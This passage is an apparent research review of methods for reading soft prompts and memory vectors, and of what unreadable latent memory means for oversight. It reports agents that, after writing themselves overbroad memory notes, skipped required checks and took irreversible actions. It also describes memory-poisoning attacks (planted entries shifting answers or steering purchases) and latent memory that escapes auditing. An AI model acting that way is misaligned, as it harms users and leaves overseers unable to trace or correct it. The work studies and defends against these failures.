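A nearest-word list comes from comparing a vector with the embedding matrix, without running the model's layers, where the vector has its effect. Four other methods pass the vector through a model and collect the output text.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | A memory vector | Let the model write out the stored text | The text, or something close to it | Plausible words in place of lost ones |
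| Self-verbalization | A soft token | Ask the model what it means | A definition or an instruction | The model acts on the vector instead of describing it |
| Patchscopes and InSPEcT | Hidden states computed from the vector | Copy them into a prompt that requests a description | A short description | Nonsense, or facts that the model added itself |
| Trained translator | A soft prompt | Feed it to a model trained on soft prompts paired with descriptions | A description of the task | A fluent description of the wrong task |

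### Reconstructing the text

The operator puts the memory vector into the input and lets the model generate text. This suits crammed vectors, from which Sastre and Rosá recovered whole passages exactly.

Memories made by encoders are harder to restore in full. *NextMem* (2026) describes an encoder trained so that its vectors can be turned back into the original factual notes. Zheng and colleagues stored each piece of evidence for a question as a vector and found that one vector was not enough to restore the evidence fully. The reconstruction error fell as they increased the number of vectors from one to two, four and eight.

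*Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) reports a larger audit of 2,910 stored blocks of text. The system restored 139,468 of 186,031 tokens, or 75%, but it restored only one block completely. On average, about 16 of a block's 64 tokens were wrong. Little is lost if those are words like "the" and "of", but they could also be names and dates. A language model fills gaps with probable text, so a reader without the original can't easily tell which words are wrong.

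Some of the correct words may also be guesses. To find out how many, the operator can repeat the reconstruction with no vector and with another document's vector, then count only the additional words recovered with the right vector. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* made a similar comparison for question answering. The average loss per answer token was 7.25 without evidence, 6.77 with the wrong evidence and 6.69 with the right evidence, so the wrong evidence alone produced about 86% of the improvement.

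Reconstruction is no help with a soft prompt trained for a behaviour, because there is no source text to restore.

### Asking the model about a new word

Self-verbalization is a model's own description of what a soft token means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by training the soft token as a new word. They added one token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. Each training example had a question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. Each example also included an answer that showed the intended concept, such as flattery or brevity, and an ordinary answer for the model to avoid.

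None of the examples defined the word. After training, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms and gave it a questionnaire of twelve requests, including one to describe what answers of this kind are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one written instruction.

To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word, which they call plug-in evaluation. If $x$ is the measured behaviour, the score is

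$$\frac{x - x_{\text{normal}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{normal}}}$$

For example, one word stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2. One synonym Gemma gave for the word was "lack", which has no obvious connection to brevity. When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma wrote 15.8 sentences on average, closing 65% of the gap between its normal answers and the training answers. "Lack" also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

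The full results for seven concepts were:

| Concept | Trained vector | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

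The descriptions did nearly as well as the vectors on average, but two of them show how a good score can mislead. The description for wrong answers scored higher than the vector itself. The training answers were factually wrong or badly flawed, whereas the description asked for an enthusiastic but confused tone, or for a random word or string of characters. Such replies are also wrong, and the score measured only wrongness, so it could not distinguish them from replies like the training answers.

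The description for frequent use of "like" specified a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone". The model's synonyms for that word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and training had started from the embedding of "single". The self-description seems to retain traces of that starting point, as nearest-word lists do. It also mentioned saying "like" often, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini took this detail from the replies. If so, the most accurate part of the description came from the model's behaviour rather than its account of the word.

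### Training the vector inside a sentence

The sentence around a vector during training may determine whether the model can describe it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, published in April 2026, tests this, starting with the four conciseness vectors for Gemma 3 4B whose nearest words were gibberish. Training made the model's next-token probabilities with the vectors match those it gave with a written instruction, "Be concise." The measure of mismatch was the KL divergence,

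$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ with the instruction and $q_i$ its probability with the vectors. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Those vectors were placed before the user's message, as usual, and closed 97% of the gap. But when asked what the instruction at the start of the message meant, the model gave garbled answers. One said that the user wanted a summary of the instruction "in a concise way", and another was just "Rewrite." With vectors trained to make the model reply in Spanish, every description came out in Spanish, because the vectors affect every token the model writes, including the description.

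The alternative was to train the vectors inside short frames, such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___", choosing a frame at random for each training step. This closed 99% of the gap for conciseness, and the model described those vectors as "Be concise." For the Spanish vectors it answered, in English, "Please respond in Spanish." The study's explanation is that the frame supplies the command, so the vectors only have to supply its content, in a place where a word would normally go. Hewitt and colleagues also trained their words inside a sentence, which may be why their model could describe them.

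A sparse autoencoder gives some evidence of what changed inside the model. It rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of learned directions $f_j$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j f_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the weights $z_j$ are zero. People label a direction, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Because the autoencoder learned from ordinary text, a poor match between the sum and $x$ suggests that the hidden state is unlike those ordinary text produces.

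In layer 17, halfway through the model, the mismatch for the ordinary conciseness vectors was about 50 times that for random tokens. For the vectors trained in frames, it was close to the random-token level. The written instruction activated 532 features in this layer. The ordinary vectors activated 5 of these, mostly features for anomalies and noise. The framed vectors activated 36, including "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity". For Spanish, the ordinary vectors activated 10 of the instruction's 210 features, and the framed vectors activated 27.

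Even so, the framed vectors activated only 36 of the 532 features (7%) that the instruction activated, though they changed the model's output almost exactly as the instruction did. Counting features can't show whether the missing ones reflect details of the written instruction that don't affect the answer, or whether the vectors work in a partly different way.

The third and last target had no ready name. The study altered the model's hidden states directly so that it wrote like a brooding literary narrator, then trained vectors to imitate the result. Ordinary training closed 76% of the gap, and training in frames closed only 66%. The framed vectors produced more readable descriptions, such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator." Others were instructions to imitate people who don't exist, such as "Iaeb Jagthos". The overlap in features rose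 from 21 to 73 of 3,579, but both sets of vectors lacked the strongest features of the original change, which concerned tone.

This evidence is early, since it comes from three targets in one small model. The method worked best on behaviours that a few words could describe completely, and few stored documents can be described that way.

### Copying hidden states into another prompt

A description may fail because the vector disturbs the prompt that asks for it. Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Patchscopes*, avoids reusing the original input:

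1. Run the model on an input that contains the vector, and save the hidden state at one position after one layer.
2. If necessary, transform the saved state to suit another layer or model.
3. Run the model on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and let the model continue.

For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced descriptions of Great Britain from an early layer, then of the Great Depression and finally of Alexander from later layers. The second prompt contains none of the original text, so a specific answer has to come from the saved state or from the model's knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the replacement can add information, so a hidden state that represents France may lead the model to write "Paris" even if the state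 contains nothing about the capital.

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, adapted the method to soft prompts. Their version, InSPEcT, uses a second prompt that lists descriptions of several other classification tasks, followed by one placeholder for each vector in the soft prompt. The model should then continue the list by describing the soft prompt's task. On two Llama models, the best descriptions named every class label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 for word overlap with the closest of several reference descriptions. The researchers wrote one of these references, and ChatGPT paraphrased it to produce the rest. Descriptions generally improved with the soft prompt's accuracy and length. These results exclude one of the five tasks, TREC, where both accuracy and descriptions were poor.

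Ramati and colleagues also trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one answer, so a model can learn to rely on them, though no task description would mention them. When the researchers used InSPEcT to elicit descriptions of the features a soft prompt used, these words appeared more often than they did for untrained vectors. The model tended to give the associated answer too often when a description contained one of these words, but showed no such bias on average when it didn't. The descriptions thus predicted errors that the researchers could check separately.

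A practical weakness is that the layers are hard to choose. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried all 1,024 combinations of source and target layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which took about 25 minutes per task, and most combinations produced nonsense. They could pick the best one because they knew the right answer. Someone who doesn't know what a vector encodes has to use a combination that worked for other vectors. When the researchers did this for new classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the class labels.

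Even a correct answer may not come from the hidden state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested readers of hidden states on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes averaged 0.38 and a reader trained for the purpose averaged 0.64. The same model scored 0.64 when given only the original text and the question. In further tests, readers that had more knowledge than the model under study used their own knowledge to answer.

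Part of this criticism doesn't apply to memories. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a trained reader may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and answer from that. This is a flaw in a tool for studying a model's reasoning, but someone inspecting a memory wants to recover the text. Answers from the reader's own knowledge are still a problem, and the remedy is again to ask the same questions with no vector and with the wrong vector.

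### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts directly into text. The idea resembles *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which are models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The translator started as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the soft prompts were made for, and training changed only a small LoRA adapter. It takes a soft prompt of 20 vectors and outputs a description.

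Training it requires many soft prompts with known descriptions, so Kongsomjit and colleagues made two collections. For the first, a language model generated 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software. They trained a soft prompt on each task and used the list of labels as its description. The second collection had 635 varied language tasks with written instructions. They kept 96 of these tasks for testing. Because the remaining 539 were few for training, they added ten paraphrases of each instruction.

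On new tasks from the first collection, the translator's descriptions included 80% of the correct labels. The table shows its results on the five tasks from Ramati and colleagues' study. Recall is the share of correct labels that appear in the description, and F1 also penalises extra labels.

| Task | Translator recall | Translator F1 | InSPEcT recall | InSPEcT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
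| SST-5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AGNews | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The second translator, which was for varied tasks, had to write whole instructions. Kongsomjit and colleagues gave these to the model in place of the soft prompts and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.70. The translator's instructions scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score, and InSPEcT's descriptions scored 13% of it.

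The 32% is probably higher than someone with an unknown vector could expect. The score of 0.22 comes from sampling ten descriptions per soft prompt and keeping the one that worked best on the task's training examples, which that person wouldn't have. Without this selection the score was 0.18. But the 32% also understates the quality of the descriptions, because the correct written instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. The translator's descriptions were therefore not much worse than the real instructions, and most of the gap seems to come from using text instead of a soft prompt.

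The model's mistaken descriptions are hard to spot because they are fluent. It described a soft prompt for rating film reviews as one for sorting messages into invitations, requests for retweets and other information. For Subj, it gave the two correct labels but wrongly said the texts were Amazon food reviews.

A correct description of the task may also reveal little about how the model will behave. One soft prompt for distinguishing pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was only 41% accurate, yet the output of the translator for classification tasks included all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translators learned to describe a task, but not to explain how the soft prompt makes the model solve it. A translator also has to be retrained for each base model.

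### Three tests for a description

We can judge any of these descriptions by three tests:

- **Prediction:** does the description let a person predict what the model will do with the vector on new inputs?
- **Substitution:** does the description, used as text in place of the vector, produce the same behaviour?
- **Omission:** does the vector have any effect that the description leaves out?

The SNLI experiment is a prediction test, and plug-in evaluation is a substitution test. Either is convincing only if the description does better than one written for a different vector and the comparison covers more than one score. Otherwise, a description that amounts to an instruction to output random characters can be mistaken for an explanation of wrong answers.

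A fluent description can pass both tests and still fail the omission test. Suppose a memory vector records that a user is vegetarian, lives in Lisbon and is allergic to penicillin, but the description says only "a vegetarian who lives in Lisbon". A reader can use the description to predict correctly which restaurants the model will recommend, and the model recommends the same ones when it receives the description instead of the vector. A tester who chooses questions by reading the description won't ask about medicine, and so won't discover that the allergy is missing.

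Random questions help, but rare effects need a lot of them. If the omitted fact matters to a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ random requests all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a fact matters in only one of every 1,000 requests, a set of 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. Even if the tests included such a case, an average over all requests would hardly change. The 99% match for "Be concise." is strong evidence about typical requests, but the remaining 1% could be a small difference on every input or a large one on a few.

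Another way to look for omissions is to turn the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together, one to describe a hidden state in words and one to rebuild the state from the words alone. The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80% of the variance among the originals and lost the rest. The researchers also tested the content of a description by editing it. They changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state. The model's rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time.

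A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the words only need to identify the hidden state. If there were two states, one model could label them "rain" and "sun", and the other could rebuild both perfectly from those labels, even if neither state had anything to do with the weather. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising departures from that style, but they still find false details. For instance, a description of a text about a dynasty may name a king the text never mentions.

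Descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked the descriptions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's hidden states during training. The descriptions improved at first, then became less informative about when a passage was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced this information with details that were more useful for rebuilding the state. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

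For a memory, planting known facts in the source text is a more direct test. *AbridgeKV* (2026) reports a test of a compressed KV cache in which a random four-digit number was inserted into a model's written reasoning and the model was later asked for it. The model recalled the number in 73% of 372 cases with the compressed cache, compared with 98% with the full cache. Applied to a description of a vector, the same test would help show where information was lost. If the model can't state the planted fact when it has the vector, the vector may not contain the fact in usable form. If the model can state the fact but the description omits it, the description is incomplete.

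### Vectors that hold many facts

No published study appears to have used self-verbalization, InSPEcT or a trained translator on memory vectors that each hold many facts. These methods have worked on vectors for one behaviour or one task. Researchers have tried reconstruction on many-fact memories, including crammed passages, ICAE's memories and the 2,910 blocks in *Beyond the Parameter Monolith*.

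Self-verbalization is unlikely to work on crammed vectors without further training, because models can do little with them except recite the stored text. Encoders such as ICAE are more promising, since a frozen model can already answer questions from their vectors. But a person learns only about the subjects they think to ask about. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that a single opaque vector can lose information needed to answer a later question without any sign of the loss, and a wrong or missing answer doesn't show whether the vector ever contained the fact.

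Descriptions are also likely to capture a memory's general subject better than its details. To read long texts with less compute, Bazzani and Mossing averaged hidden states from neighbouring positions before describing them. A secret word that appeared mainly at one position became harder to recover as they averaged over more positions. Signs that the model had invented information were spread over a longer stretch, and these became easier to find until the average extended beyond that stretch. In a memory that averages neighbouring positions, a phone number would be more like the secret word, and the topic of a conversation more like the signs of invented information.

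A description's length also limits how much of a vector's information it can convey. At about 3 bits per token, a 30-token description would carry about 90 bits, or 2% of the 4,866 bits that a crammed vector supplied for book text. A complete description would have to be nearly as long as the passage itself.

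## What unreadable memory means for oversight

Anyone with a copy of the files, including an outside auditor, can inspect a text memory without access to the model that uses it. An operator can search a million stored notes for the word "password", compare today's version of a note with last week's, and correct a wrong address.

A word search finds nothing in memory vectors because they are lists of numbers. Comparing two vectors may not show whether they hold the same text, since optimisation can produce many different vectors that store the same passage. To find out what a vector does, an auditor needs the model that reads it, and even then current methods can miss a fact without any sign that they have.

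Persistence makes the problem more serious. A vector that a model uses while reasoning normally disappears after the answer, but the system can retrieve a saved vector again and again. If a company's agents share one memory store and run 10,000 sessions a day, an entry retrieved in 1% of sessions affects 100 of them every day until someone finds it. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on text memories, points out that the conversation that planted a harmful entry may look innocent and that the damage may appear only much later.

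### A forecast, and what products store today

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a future in which this kind of memory is normal. In March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain builds a model that reasons by passing vectors back to itself instead of writing in text. The model's long-term memory is "a bundle of vectors instead of text". Some of its memory banks last for a single task, while others are shared by all the agents that serve one person, company or type of job.

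The scenario estimates that a vector could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token, which it takes to carry 16.6 bits. Measured figures for input vectors are lower. A crammed vector gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 290 times as much information as a token, and only for reciting text.

According to *AI 2027*, no leading company was known by April 2025 to have built its best models to feed their own vectors back into themselves. The scenario suggests that training such models was too inefficient, because they have to process a text one token at a time. This is a smaller obstacle for memory, because an encoder can finish a memory vector before the model reads the text that follows, so the model can still process that text all at once.

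No deployed product is publicly known to store memory vectors. The closest known case is compaction, which shortens long conversations. OpenAI's documentation describes an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next request and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a passage saying the item preserves the model's "latent understanding". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar item, which developers must send back unmodified.

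The encrypted item may well contain ordinary text, although the phrase "latent understanding" suggests vectors. *Context Compaction Showdown* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's server decrypts the item and adds an instruction that introduces a summary to the model. If the item is text, OpenAI can read the memory but its customers can't. OpenAI couldn't simply read the memory either if it were stored as vectors.

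Outsiders can't tell from an encrypted item which of the two it contains, so they depend on companies to disclose it. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asked that AI companies ideally share whether memories used by several agents are stored in latent form, as a model's internal vectors.

That question is separate from a dispute in the same month over OpenAI's Astra model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, summarises a news report that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation before it produces text. Safety researchers worried that less of its reasoning would appear as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, but did not deny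 that Astra uses recurrence.

Recurrent depth concerns computation within a run and does not require a system to save anything for later sessions, so a model that uses it can keep all its memories as text. Memory vectors work with models that have no recurrent depth, including the frozen Llama and Qwen models in most of the experiments described so far.

### What text memory loses

Vectors have advantages. Memorilla, for example, was much faster than reading many documents in full, and more accurate on some benchmarks. Text also records some kinds of experience poorly. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent working from images loses spatial layout, details of on-screen controls and continuity over time when it converts what it sees into words. A system could instead save screenshots, which people can inspect, but they take up far more space.

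Text memories can also mislead their readers, because systems usually compress them and words that express doubt are easily lost. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, measured this with 60 claims, each with a note of its source and certainty. One version of each note gave this information in brackets after the claim, and the other gave it in labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor".

A model then had to compress eight notes, seven of them filler, into a total of 25 or 12 words. A separate run of the model, which saw only the result, judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared with its qualification, or was missing. The table shows how often the qualification survived:

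| Model and claims | Labelled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Many of these failures removed the whole claim, which is harmless in one respect. The dangerous failure is to keep a rumour but state it as fact. With the 25-word limit, Haiku did this to 28% of the claims with brackets and 11% of those with labelled fields. The limits were extremely tight, and Kwon does not claim an effect at looser ones. Both models also come from the same company.

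Making a note longer did not preserve its qualification, but labels helped on both models. They worked less well when sources disagreed, because the format had only one field for the source. Labels also let a program reject any record whose certainty field reads "asserted" if the original conversation expressed doubt.

An error of this kind can last because a stored memory outlives the conversation that could have corrected it (*FACTWASH*, 2026). In tests reported in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned a passing remark that Alice had been promoted to admin into a plain statement of fact. Alice later lost admin access, but the correction never reached the memory. An agent that used the memory to decide on Alice's requests wrongly granted 69% of them with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, though each figure comes from only 16 requests. When the correction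 was part of the same conversation, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none of the requests.

When the memory stated outright that Alice was an admin, all five models tested wrongly granted 81% of requests. When "probably" was added, the two Claude models wrongly granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Someone who inspected the version without "probably" would have seen an ordinary fact, with no sign that it began as a casual remark.

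Giving the agent a reliable directory of access rights eliminated the wrong decisions in the three models tested with it. This works without anyone reading the memory, so it should also help an agent that stores its memories as vectors.

Notes that seem reasonable can also cause harm. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote itself a note, which the software loaded in later sessions with high-stakes tasks. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check and took an irreversible action in less than 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the task.

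A careful reader could have spotted a problem in many of the notes. On a five-level scale, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. One note ended with "Just proceed" after a claim that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions. But a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, and Liang and colleagues conclude that reading notes is not enough to audit them. Even raw transcripts, which reproduce the user's words without exaggeration, raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60%.

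In another experiment, users described how uncritical feedback had hurt them. When given notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An auditor might see nothing wrong with a note that asks for rigorous criticism.

Reading a memory is therefore not enough to predict its effects, but it does make errors easier to trace. The researchers could find where the meaning changed by comparing each note with the user's instruction and each compressed claim with its source. If the memories had been vectors, the researchers could have measured the unsafe actions but not traced them to a particular sentence.

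### Saving the source beside the vector

One compromise is to save the text from which the system made each vector, so that the operator can search the text, correct it and encode it again. For a short conversation, the text adds only about 20% to the space Memorilla's embedding takes up.

Some text memories already keep links to their sources. MEMIR, the system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026), connects every stored claim to the passages that support it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* argues more generally for keeping originals. Summaries, like vectors, can't restore what they left out. Among memories of the same size, those that can fetch the original do better on questions about discarded details.

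A copy of the source text doesn't prove what the vector does, because the vector may not have come from that text. If an encoder made the vector, an auditor can check by running the same encoder on the text again, which should give the same vector apart from rounding. This test doesn't work for vectors made by optimisation, which differ from run to run.

Even a vector that comes from the text may misrepresent it, as ICAE's sometimes did. A vector can also have effects that no source document explains. Training can teach a system to influence the reader in the same way whatever the text says, as happened with one variant of Memorilla. In principle, an attacker with access to the training could use this to add a harmful effect, and every source text would still look normal.

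Comparing a memory with its source is difficult even when both are text. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined memories that their citations did not fully support and found that nearly 60% of them had support elsewhere in the earlier conversation. Different models used as checkers rejected unsupported memories inconsistently, and more detailed checks sometimes rejected valid ones.

A text checker can't read a vector, so an auditor can directly compare the vector with its source text only through the model's behaviour. The auditor asks the model the same questions, once with the text and once with the vector, and looks for differences in the answers. This can reveal a lost or distorted fact, but only if one of the questions depends on that fact.

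### Keeping the important parts as text

Another compromise is to store only part of the memory as vectors. LatentPress keeps the user's turns as text, and the agentic soft tokens described earlier leave identifiers and numbers uncompressed. OpenAI's compaction also keeps all earlier user messages word for word, according to the documentation quoted in the forum post.

Keeping exact values as text protects the details that compression damages most, and lets an auditor search for an account number. It does less to reveal what the agent will do with the account. The harmful notes in the confirmation experiment contained a general rule, which a system that protected only exact values would have compressed. Keeping permissions and standing instructions as text too, and using vectors for background material, would be better for oversight. The vectors could still change how the model applies those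 instructions, so the two would need to be tested together.

Training vectors so that a model can describe them would avoid splitting the memory. The most promising method so far is to train the vectors inside a sentence, but this has worked only for a few simple behaviours.

### Learned codes

A memory can also consist of entries from a fixed list of learned codes. In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (March 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues added about 8,000 such codes to the vocabulary of small Qwen3 models as new tokens. They trained one model to rewrite texts in these codes and another to turn the codes back into words or answer questions from them. The first model varies the number of codes by passage and tends to use more for passages that are hard to predict. At a nominal compression of 4×, each code replaced an average of 5.1 tokens.

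A memory made of codes from a fixed list is easier to audit than one made of free vectors. An auditor can list every memory that contains a given code and see exactly which codes changed between two versions. Codes also limit how much hidden information a memory can hold. Each code chosen from a list of 8,000 carries at most 13 bits, whereas a single vector optimized to store text can hold thousands.

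An auditor who sees code 87 doesn't know what it means. Ordinary token numbers are just as arbitrary, but we can read 15043 as "Hello" because Llama's tokenizer has a fixed table that maps one to the other. The learned codes have no such table, and it may be impossible to write one. Li and colleagues found that the same code can produce different words in different contexts, and that one sentence can have several valid code sequences. They do not claim that a code has a fixed meaning.

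The codes are not random either. For example, two differently worded sentences about a government's economic reforms shared codes 42 and 87. Li and colleagues compared the passages in which each code appeared and found an average similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical. This figure is hard to judge without the same measurement for randomly paired passages, because software that compares texts this way often rates unrelated ones as fairly similar.

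To read a continuous-embedding memory, an auditor needs the model that decodes it, and the decoded text is only partly reliable. At 4× compression, reconstructed Wikipedia texts scored 99.3 out of 100 for overlap with the originals when the model was given the preceding original text. When it had to continue from its own earlier output, the score was 58.2 for texts of 100 tokens and 37.7 for texts of 500. An auditor would not have the original text to supply, so the lower scores are the relevant ones.

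Each code also holds too little information to fully specify the text it replaces. At a nominal 8× compression, each code stood for 9.4 tokens on average, or about 28 bits at roughly 3 bits per token. That is more than twice what one code can convey, so the decoding model must guess much of the text.

### Auditing a memory after something goes wrong

Some ways of investigating a memory don't depend on reading it. MemAudit was designed for text memories, but parts of its procedure would also work on vectors. Tan and colleagues tested it on agents whose memories contained planted entries. In one test, these told the agent to shift the letter of its multiple-choice answer whenever a question contained the word "food". In another, they steered people shopping for a toothbrush towards one brand. The audit works as follows:

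1. Collect the harmful outputs, the requests that led to them and the memories that the agent retrieved.
2. Remove one retrieved memory, run the request again, and record whether the harm disappears. Repeat this for each retrieved memory.
3. Compare the entries across the whole store, and give a high score to any that contradict others on similar subjects.
4. Combine the scores from steps 2 and 3, delete the entries that rank highest, and test the agent again.

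If $y$ is the original output for a request $q$, and $y_{-i}$ is the output without memory $m_i$, the score in step 2 is

$$I(m_i) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-i})$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. A memory scores 1 if removing it prevents the harm.

With GPT-4o, the audit reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to zero on the questions and from 83.3% to zero in the shopping test. Deleting the same number of entries at random did not help. These results may somewhat overstate how well the audit works, because they depend on how the two scores are weighted. With 60% of the weight on removal, attacks almost never succeeded after the audit, but with 40% or 80% they still succeeded 19 to 40% of the time.

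Not all of these steps would carry over to vectors:

| Step | One vector for each document | One vector for many facts |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the agent used | Possible | Possible |
| Remove a memory and repeat the request | Possible, but may be slow | Finds the vector, not the fact |
| Look for contradictions | Needs the source text | Needs the source text |
| Delete and test again | Possible | Also deletes harmless facts |

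Auditors can test a vector memory by removing it and repeating the request, because they judge only the output. *AI 2027* describes a similar hypothetical check, in which researchers erase a model's memory, ask the same question in a different way and compare the answers.

The number of repetitions could be a problem. In the question test, each request retrieved only five memories. In Memorilla, every stored document can influence the soft tokens, so any of them could have contributed to a harmful output. At 0.74 seconds per answer, testing 512 documents one by one would take about six minutes per output.

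The search for contradictions does not work on stored vectors, because it uses a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. With some vectors, an operator can tell that two entries concern the same subject, but not whether they contradict each other, since "the budget is 18" and "the budget is 19" are likely to have very similar vectors. Operators who have kept the source texts can search those instead, but will miss any harmful effect that the texts don't explain.

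Losing this step would matter because when Tan and colleagues used only the removal score, attacks on text memories still succeeded 28 to 34% of the time on the questions and 46 to 48% of the time in the shopping test. Removing one entry often changes nothing if another has the same effect.

An operator can also read a suspicious text entry before deleting it. An instruction to change answers about food is plainly malicious, whereas a vector with a high score might be a useful memory that happened to contribute to one bad answer. Operators can search text entries before any harm occurs, but they can't begin the removal test until someone has noticed a harmful output.

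The audit failed when planted entries made up about a quarter of the store. Attacks then succeeded 40 to 87% of the time after the audit, because the planted entries supported one another and no longer stood out. For such cases, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory. An operator can do this without reading any vectors, but must know which version predates the first harmful entry, and that is much harder to establish when the entries are unreadable.
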